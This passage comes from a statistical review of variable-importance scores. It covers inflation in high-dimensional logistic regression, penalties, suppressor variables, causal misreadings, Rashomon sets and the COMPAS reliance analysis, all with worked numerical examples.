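*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extends the theory to correlated normal predictors. The inflation factor is still the same for every coefficient, and the VIF multiplies the variance of each estimate. In the setting with 800 predictors, a null predictor with a VIF of 5.3 would get a larger coefficient than an independent predictor with a true coefficient of 0.10 in about 42% of samples, compared with 34% under classical theory.

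Analysts can correct for the inflation if they know the variance of the log-odds. Sur and Candès estimate it by fitting the model to ever smaller random subsets until some weighted sum of the predictors separates the two groups perfectly. The stronger the predictors are together, the larger the subset at which this happens. Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on 4,000 observations of 800 correlated predictors. The corrected p-value for a null predictor fell below 5% in 5.2% of samples, compared with 10.7% for the usual p-value. The correction also worked in a simulation of genetic data, where the predictors were not normally distributed.

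### Penalised logistic models

A penalty can keep the coefficients finite, but its effect on the ranking depends on what it shrinks. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression*, study a penalty that moves the responses towards one half. With one predictor for every five observations, they replace responses of 0 and 1 with 0.083 and 0.917 and then fit an ordinary logistic regression.

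The estimates always exist, but they can be much too small. In a mild case, with five observations per predictor and log-odds with a variance of 0.9, they average 91% of the true coefficients. With more predictors or stronger effects, they shrink so much that Sterzinger and Kosmidis call the unadjusted estimates "practically useless" in most of the settings they considered. A single factor again applies to every coefficient, even when normal predictors are correlated. Dividing by that factor therefore restores the sizes, and the shrinkage itself does not change the average order.

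In *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023) conjecture, based on a large computer experiment, that a simple rescaling also works well for another penalty that depends on the predictors' values, even where unpenalised estimates do not exist.

Ridge penalties do change the order, because they shrink the coefficients. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) notes that ridge regression changes the coefficients of the most correlated predictors most, and illustrates this with two predictors correlated at 0.90. More data reduce the problem only if the penalty becomes weaker relative to the data. *The Impact of Regularization on High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) derives formulas for the performance of penalised logistic models, which an analyst can use to choose the best penalty for a given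 performance measure. But a penalty that gives the best predictions may still shift importance from a useful predictor to a null one, as ridge did in the three-predictor example.

### Noise in the response and in the predictors

More noise in the response leaves some population scores unchanged and shrinks others. The table increases the noise variance in the three-predictor example and keeps everything else the same:

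| Noise variance | 1 | 5 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared of the correct model | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Unchanged by noise** | | | |
| Permutation importance of x1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drop-column importance of x1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Shapley share of x1, in units of variance | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| **Shrinks with noise** | | | |
| Shapley share of x1, as a share of y's variance | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
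| Standardised coefficient of x1 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Error after shuffling x1 / original error | 9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Typical t-statistic of x1 with 100 observations | 8.7 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

More noise shrinks scores that are divided by the total variance, the error or the standard error. Percentages of the explained variance stay the same, because they exclude the noise. The population ranking within each measure also stays the same, since noise affects all predictors alike.

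Estimated rankings get worse as the noise variance increases. The bias in the permutation score of x2, the null predictor, is proportional to this variance, so with 100 observations it grows from 0.085 to 3.8 in the last column. On average, x2 then scores almost twice as high as x3, whose average score stays at 2.

Logistic regression fixes the variance of the noise in the hidden score, so a noisier process has smaller coefficients. Its permutation and drop-column scores under log loss are also lower.

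Noise in a predictor can change the population ranking. Suppose an analyst measures x1 with an independent error of variance 0.25. Because x2 is correlated with x1, it carries some of the information lost to the error. The best linear model gives x1 a coefficient of 0.86 and x2 one of 1.02, and the permutation scores are 1.9 for x1, 2.1 for x2 and 2 for x3. The predictor that was null when x1 was measured exactly now ranks first, and more data would not change this ranking. Strictly, x2 is no longer null, because it improves predictions from the imperfect measurement.

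### Repeated shuffles and repeated fits

Software often reports an importance score with a standard deviation from repeated shuffles. This standard deviation measures only the randomness of the shuffling. In the example with coefficients of 1.0 and 0.8, enough shuffles of one fitted model would show beyond doubt which of its two coefficients is larger, but in 38% of samples the fitted coefficients are in the opposite order from those in the population.

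Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets for variable importance: one fitted model, the fitting method at a given sample size, and the process that produced the data. A test on held-out observations is enough for the first. The other two require refitting the model on different samples of the data.

Refits on resampled data are not independent, because they share many observations. The usual standard error, which divides by the square root of the number of refits, is therefore too small. The corrected t-test that Burk and colleagues implement replaces the factor 1/J in the variance, where J is the number of refits, with:

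1/J + (test observations / training observations)

One paper cites an evaluation that recommends 10 to 15 refits for permutation importance, and another that recommends 25 refits with 90% of the data used for training. In the second setting, the corrected standard error is 1.9 times the usual one. The paper notes that nobody has specifically investigated the test for drop-column importance. It leaves out the usual intervals for SAGE values because it is unclear how often they contain the true value.

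### Confidence statements about ranks

*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) constructs intervals for the ranks themselves, such as "between second and fifth", which intervals for scores do not directly provide. All the intervals contain the true ranks simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the guarantee still holds if the analyst reports only the top predictors after seeing the results. According to the paper, the intervals can be wide.

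*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) argues that procedures of this kind lose much of their power because they correct for every pair of predictors. Twenty predictors form 190 pairs. In the example with coefficients of 1.0 and 0.8, an analyst who tests only that pair needs about 3,800 observations for an even chance of establishing the order. A simple correction for 190 comparisons raises that number to about 13,300.

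Another option is to identify only the K predictors with the highest scores. The same paper reviews algorithms that do this for Shapley values and finds their guarantees limited. Some guarantees depend on the gaps between the true values, which the analyst does not know. One allows a wrong predictor into the top K if its value is close enough to those that belong there. This seems reasonable, since predictors with nearly equal importance are usually interchangeable for the user's purpose.

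The guarantees also apply only to the quantity that the repeated scores estimate. Intervals based on many scores from one fitted model can be narrow and still miss the population value.

### Averaging models before scoring them

An analyst who has fitted several models can either compute variable importance for each one and average the results, or average the models' predictions and compute importance once for the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the predictions, especially for drop-column importance and SAGE.

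Their argument starts from the error of a flexible model relative to the best possible predictor. A drop-column score compares two fitted models, so it contains the difference between their two excess errors. Averaging the scores makes this difference less variable but does not shrink it. Averaging the predictions makes both models better. With B models whose predictions have a correlation of ρ, Paillard and colleagues find that the second option multiplies the main part of the score's error by:

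ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

With ten models, the factor is 0.55 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.91 if ρ is 0.9, so averaging helps little unless the models differ. The formula also assumes that the full and reduced models have the same systematic error, because averaging only reduces errors that vary between models.

The tests used three simulated responses with 20 predictors and as much noise as signal. With 512 observations and neural networks, scoring the averaged model gave more accurate drop-column scores for all three responses and better separated useful from useless predictors. The gain was larger when the networks were trained on different resamples of the data than when they differed only in their random starting weights. In further tests, the predictor rankings were also more consistent across different parts of the data.

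Boosted models predicted body mass index from 50 blood proteins, preselected from 2,922, in data from 46,382 UK Biobank participants. The average of ten models had an R-squared of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for a typical single model. Two insulin-related proteins had clearly higher importance when the averaged model was scored than when each model was scored separately and the scores were averaged, which gave values hard to distinguish from zero. The clearer result is biologically plausible, but the true scores are unknown.

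Paillard and colleagues expect little difference between the two options for permutation and conditional permutation importance, because the same model predicts before and after the shuffle and its excess error cancels. This holds for conditional permutation, because the shuffled data follow the same distribution as the original data. Ordinary permutation changes the distribution when predictors are correlated, so the errors may not cancel. In the earlier example with two kinds of tree, the two options gave very different scores. The simulations by Paillard and colleagues would not have shown such a gap, because their correlations were at most 0.3.

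### Sampling the useful predictors more often

With more predictors than observations, least squares has no unique solution, and a drop-column score from a single penalised model can be too noisy to use. The method in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, called LAMPS, instead gets the scores from averages of many small models, as described earlier, and adjusts each predictor's chance of entering them:

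1. Give every predictor the same small chance of entering a model, for example 12%.
2. Train the models, each on a random 40% of the observations, and compute the drop-column scores.
3. Raise the chances of predictors with high scores, up to a limit of 80%, and lower the others.
4. Repeat for up to five rounds, then select the predictors whose chance is above 40%.

The limit matters for correlated predictors. Because no predictor enters every model, there are always some models that contain a useful predictor without its substitute, and its value can be detected in those models. In a simple theoretical case, the method selects a useful predictor even if another one duplicates it exactly, whereas the useful predictor's ordinary drop-column score would be zero.

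The disadvantage is that a null predictor substituting for a real one also gets credit from the models that lack the real one. In a simulation with 500 observations and 100 predictors, the chance of such a substitute first rose and then fell below the selection threshold, but only for correlations up to 0.7. LAMPS might therefore select x2 in the three-predictor example, where the correlation is 0.9.

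The main tests used 200 observations of 500 predictors, ten of them useful, with correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring predictors. In the linear design, each small model had about 60 predictors and 80 observations, so ordinary least squares could fit it. When the useful predictors were neighbours, LAMPS selected them more accurately than the lasso and four other methods at both nonzero correlations. When they were scattered among null predictors, every method did worse, though LAMPS was still among the best. The scattered arrangement is the harder test because when useful predictors are neighbours, their closest substitutes are mostly useful too.

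The proof that LAMPS selects exactly the right predictors assumes that all the predictors are independent. The method is better suited to selecting predictors than to ranking them, because the sampling probabilities of all strong predictors end up at or near the same limit.

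## How importance scores mislead people who explain models

People often misread correct importance scores. They may take a low score to mean that a predictor is irrelevant, or a high score to mean that it causes the response. They may also treat one model's score as a fact about the world, even when the model predicts poorly or an equally accurate model gives a different score.

### Low scores and irrelevance

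In the bird survey that Soares analysed, land use was the second-best predictor on its own but had the lowest drop-column importance. Its score was low because the other five predictors together carry almost all of the same information. A conservation planner who saw only the score might conclude that land use doesn't matter to the bird.

*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) describes a way to tell a replaceable predictor from a useless one. It splits a drop-column score into what the predictor explains alone, what its interactions add, and what its dependence on other predictors adds or removes. In the three-predictor example, the score of 0.76 for x1 is 4 + 0 − 3.24. The large negative part shows that x1 is informative but replaceable. For a predictor unrelated to everything else, all three parts would be zero. These results depend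 on the type of model, so the paper suggests repeating the analysis with several types.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable improves predictions even though it is unrelated to the response. Suppose z and d are independent, each with variance 1, and:

x1 = z + d

x2 = d

y = z

The predictor x2 is only noise, but the same noise is also in x1. Subtracting x2 from x1 recovers the response exactly, so the best model is x1 − x2, with an R-squared of 1. Without x2, the best model is half of x1, with an R-squared of 0.5.

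| Population value | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Drop-column importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share (LMG) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| PMVD | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Hoffman–Pratt product | 1 | 0 |

Shuffling x2 makes the model subtract another observation's noise, which leaves an error with variance 2. The Shapley share of x2 is 0.25, the average of its gain when it enters first (0) and its gain when it enters last (0.5). Its Hoffman–Pratt share is zero because its covariance with y is zero.

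*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then gets a positive importance score, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one age group.

Haufe et al. raised the problem for brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates. A large coefficient for a location does not show that the function originates there, because the model may use that location only to cancel noise from another one.

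Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a classification problem. The response z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, x1 is z plus noise, and x2 is only noise, correlated with the noise in x1. If the noise has standard deviation s1 in x1 and the two noises have correlation c, the permutation importance of x2 is:

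2α²c²s1²

Here α is the coefficient of x1 after rescaling the two coefficients so that their squares add up to 1. The score is positive whenever the noises are correlated. For noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give 1.91 for x1 and 0.51 for x2.

Haufe and colleagues list other methods that give suppressors positive importance, including Shapley values, SHAP and LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods performed poorly on data with suppressors.

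The proposed minimum requirement is the statistical association property, under which a predictor may have nonzero importance only if it is statistically associated with the response. Of the scores in the table, only the variance a predictor explains alone and the Hoffman–Pratt product meet it.

The association property conflicts with the minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, under which a predictor has zero importance exactly when it adds no information given the others. Because x2 adds information once x1 is known, the minimal axiom requires a positive score for x2, while the association property requires zero.

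Haufe and colleagues worry that users will think a suppressor "carries indispensible discriminative information". That belief is only partly mistaken, because removing the suppressor x2 from the model halves the explained variance, even though x2 by itself has no information about y. A positive score misleads only if the user takes it as evidence that x2 and y are associated.

### Remedies for suppressors and their limits

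The 2014 neuroimaging paper proposed replacing each coefficient with the covariance between the predictor and the model's prediction, which its authors call an activation pattern. In the suppressor example, the prediction equals z, so the pattern is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Applied researchers use this method. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its coefficients to patterns because raw coefficients can give weight to brain sources with no relevant signal.

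For least squares, however, the pattern is just marginal association, because the residuals are uncorrelated with every predictor. Ranking by the pattern therefore places the null predictor x2 second in the three-predictor example. The method excludes suppressors but includes predictors that are only correlated with useful ones. This is consistent with the association property, which restricts only predictors not associated with the response.

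Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, questioned how often suppressors matter in practice. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one resting epilepsy patient and randomly labelled stretches of the recording as condition A or B. They then added an artificial signal to some electrodes during condition A, varying the signal's strength and the number of electrodes. They trained linear classifiers to tell the conditions apart.

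Electrodes without the added signal rarely ranked among the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and widespread. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, although researchers often treat the results of such tests as the truth.

The suppressor example behaves similarly. If the variance of d falls from 1 to 0.1, the permutation importance of x2 falls from 2 to 0.2, while that of x1 falls only from 4 to 2.2. Suppressors therefore matter most when noise is strong relative to the signal. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that it is hard to tell whether this is true of a real dataset, and their evidence comes from one patient and one kind of recording.

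Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the pattern method to nonlinear models by calculating patterns separately around each observation. They test it on three predictors:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The response is the sign of s1 × s2, where s1, s2 and d are independent and normal with mean zero. LIME and a version of SHAP gave x3 substantial importance, while the new method gave it almost none.

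But x1 and x2 are not individually associated with the response either, because the sign of the product is independent of the sign of s1. Under the association property, all three predictors should score zero, yet x1 and x2 count as important in the example. A rule based on each predictor's individual association cannot distinguish suppressors from predictors that matter only through interactions.

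### High scores and causes

A suppressor can also suggest a false cause. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and carbohydrate intake averages 60.

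A patient with a reading of 129 who ate 60 units of carbohydrate at breakfast has a 15% probability of diabetes. If the patient ate only 35 units, breakfast explains less of the high reading, and the probability rises to 91%. At 85 units, it falls to 0.3%. The Shapley values correctly reflect that more carbohydrate lowers the predicted probability, but interpreting this as a causal effect would mean concluding that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

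Glucose also has a high importance, but in this model diabetes raises glucose, not the reverse. Skipping breakfast would lower an average patient's reading by 24 without changing whether the patient has diabetes. Both predictors help diagnose diabetes without causing it.

Martin and Haufe propose a causal version of Shapley values, calculated as if the other predictors were set to given values rather than observed. Under this version, carbohydrates have no importance. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which many users of importance scores do not have. Glucose keeps its positive importance, so a high value does not identify a cause even with the diagram.

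Such mistakes matter when people use a model to choose what to change. A bank might explain a refused loan by naming the predictors whose values would have to change for the model to approve it. Haufe and colleagues point out that changing these predictors need not change the applicant's chance of repaying. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same criticism of choosing interventions based on scores that assign importance to suppressors.

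Fisher and colleagues prove that permutation importance has a causal meaning for a binary treatment under strong conditions. The model must be the true regression function. The other predictors must account for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, and both groups must occur at every combination of those predictors' values.

Even when a treatment is randomized, its importance score does not show whether it helps. Suppose half the patients receive the treatment and the noise has variance 1. If the treatment raises everyone's response by 2, shuffling the treatment variable triples the model's mean squared error. The error also triples if the treatment raises the response by 2 for half the patients and lowers it by 2 for the rest, provided the model captures this difference. The score depends on the average squared effect, so benefit and harm count equally. Without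 randomization, even the existence of an effect is uncertain, because the same regression can fit different causal structures, as Grömping's diagrams show.

### Scores from models that predict poorly

Ewald and colleagues construct a model that is useless for prediction but whose predictors have large importance scores. The response y and the predictor x1 are independent with variance 1, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the model predicts x1 − x2. Every prediction is therefore zero, and R-squared is zero. Shuffling either predictor raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so both have a permutation importance of 2.

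The model in the suppressor example has the same formula, x1 − x2, and the same permutation importance for x2, which is 2. But one model predicts perfectly and the other not at all, so anyone who reports an importance score should also report the model's accuracy on new data.

Low accuracy alone does not make the scores wrong, though. When noise reduced the R-squared of the three-predictor example to 0.10, the correct model still had permutation scores of 8, 0 and 2. A moderately accurate model can also mislead, as when a linear model explained half the variance through a stand-in for a curved effect. The risk depends on how much worse the model predicts than the best possible one. Analysts can't measure this difference directly, but if a more flexible model predicts much better, they should not treat the original model's scores as facts about the data.

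### Equally accurate models that disagree

Several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different predictors. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues respond by reporting a range of scores, called model class reliance, instead of one model's score. The calculation has three steps:

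1. Choose a class of models, such as all linear regressions, and a reference model that predicts well.
2. Keep every model in the class whose error exceeds that of the reference model by no more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Report the lowest and highest permutation importance of each predictor among these models.

In the three-predictor example, the best linear model has an error of 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the covariance formula for permutation importance gives these ranges:

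| Permutation importance | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Range if x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 | 3.5 to 14.3 | about 0 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Range if x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99 | about 0 to 35.7 | about 0 to 9.9 | 1.4 to 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.9, x1 ranks first, x3 second and x2 last in every model within the tolerance. At 0.99, some models within the tolerance don't use x1 at all, because its drop-column importance is only 0.08. That is less than the tolerance, so a model without x1 is still accurate enough to include. In general, if a predictor's drop-column importance is below the tolerance, the range of its importance across these models includes zero.

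Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The company does not publish its formula, so they trained flexible models to predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from public records of 3,373 defendants in Florida. The tolerance was 10% of the model's error. Importance here is their ratio of errors, so 1 means no reliance:

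| Predictors shuffled together | Reference model | Range | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raised the error by at most 56% in any of the accurate models, while shuffling the other three predictors raised it by at least 77%. The ranges don't overlap, so this comparison doesn't depend on which accurate model an analyst chooses.

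The conclusion about COMPAS itself also assumes that at least one accurate model relies on these predictors as much as COMPAS does. Even though the range for race and sex is low, other predictors, such as the number of prior offences, could still act as proxies for race, as some did in Dorador's mortgage data.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) examines how much importance rankings depend on the choice of model. It compares the ranking from the single best small decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 nearly optimal trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The single tree's ranking reached a tau of 0.7 on only five datasets, while the ranking from the best 100 trees reached it on 17. On one dataset, tau rose from 0.02 with one tree to 0.59 with 100. An analyst may therefore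 need only a modest number of good models to see much of the disagreement between their rankings.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) searches for the best logistic models that use only ten predictors. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, 1,000 predictors and strong correlation, the search found 1,000 nearly optimal models. Predictor 599 appeared in place of predictor 600, but the two had similar importance across the collection. A user who saw only one model might wrongly conclude that only one of the two mattered.

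Averaging importance scores over good models can also mislead. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two perfectly collinear predictors and two equally good models that each rely on a different predictor. The averaged scores suggest that both predictors matter moderately, which is true of neither model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which studies models that predict equally well from different genes, recommends checking whether the models' explanations cluster around a single explanation before summarising them as one with some uncertainty.

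*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) widens the importance ranges to allow for unmeasured predictors. The user has to specify how well a model could still predict if the missing predictors were held fixed, and how much the importance scores could vary with those predictors. In tests on four partly simulated datasets with a hidden predictor, the widened ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended.

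They also studied data on whether 10,459 people repaid a line of credit. The share of a person's accounts with an outstanding balance looked important when it was the only predictor, but the range of its importance scores included zero once the model had other predictors. A risk score from an outside agency remained important in every good model that used the measured predictors.

The importance of the agency's risk score could fall to zero if users considered models with 68% accuracy, compared with 71% for the best one. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that more interpretable predictors "could easily replace" the score. This is too strong, because they did not find such a replacement and their analysis shows only that the data do not rule one out.

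### How people use the scores

People are more likely to misread an importance score when they choose it for reasons other than what it measures. Ewald and colleagues cite a study of practitioners in which most participants relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication, to choose a method. Ewald and colleagues take this as a sign that practitioners lack clear guidelines for the choice.

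Haufe and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI systems. In some of these, people's trust after seeing an explanation was also unrelated to the system's accuracy. In one cited study, people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

These findings concern explanation tools in general and don't measure how often people wrongly conclude that a predictor with a high importance score is a cause or that one with a low score is irrelevant. An experiment could measure this by giving people the scores from a known equation, such as the three-predictor example, and asking them what would happen if someone changed or removed x2.

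### Sound uses

The scores are still useful despite these mistakes. Fisher and colleagues suggest using permutation importance to decide which predictors to measure precisely and to find situations in which a model might fail. In the suppressor example, the score of 2 for x2 is a useful warning that a faulty measurement of x2 would ruin the predictions, even though x2 has no relation to the response.

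Scores can also help to debug a model. Haufe and colleagues mention a study in which explanation methods helped reveal that an image classifier relied on a watermark. An importance score alone cannot show whether such a predictor stands in for the response or is a suppressor, which only removes noise, but the predictor's marginal association with the response helps to distinguish the two. A watermark that appears mostly on images of one class is strongly associated with the response, while a suppressor has no marginal association with it.

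An auditor should take similar care with race or sex. Suppose x2 in the suppressor example were a protected characteristic. The model's predictions would be independent of x2, because subtracting x2 removes its influence on x1, but an auditor might mistake its permutation importance of 2 for evidence of discrimination. To find out whether predictions differ between groups, the auditor has to compare the predictions directly.

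The best score for screening depends on how the selected variables will be used. A researcher looking for early signs of a disease can rank measurements by marginal association and follow up the strongest ones, since each is informative by itself. This ranking is a poor way to choose predictors for a model. In the suppressor example, it would discard x2, and R-squared would fall from 1 to 0.5.
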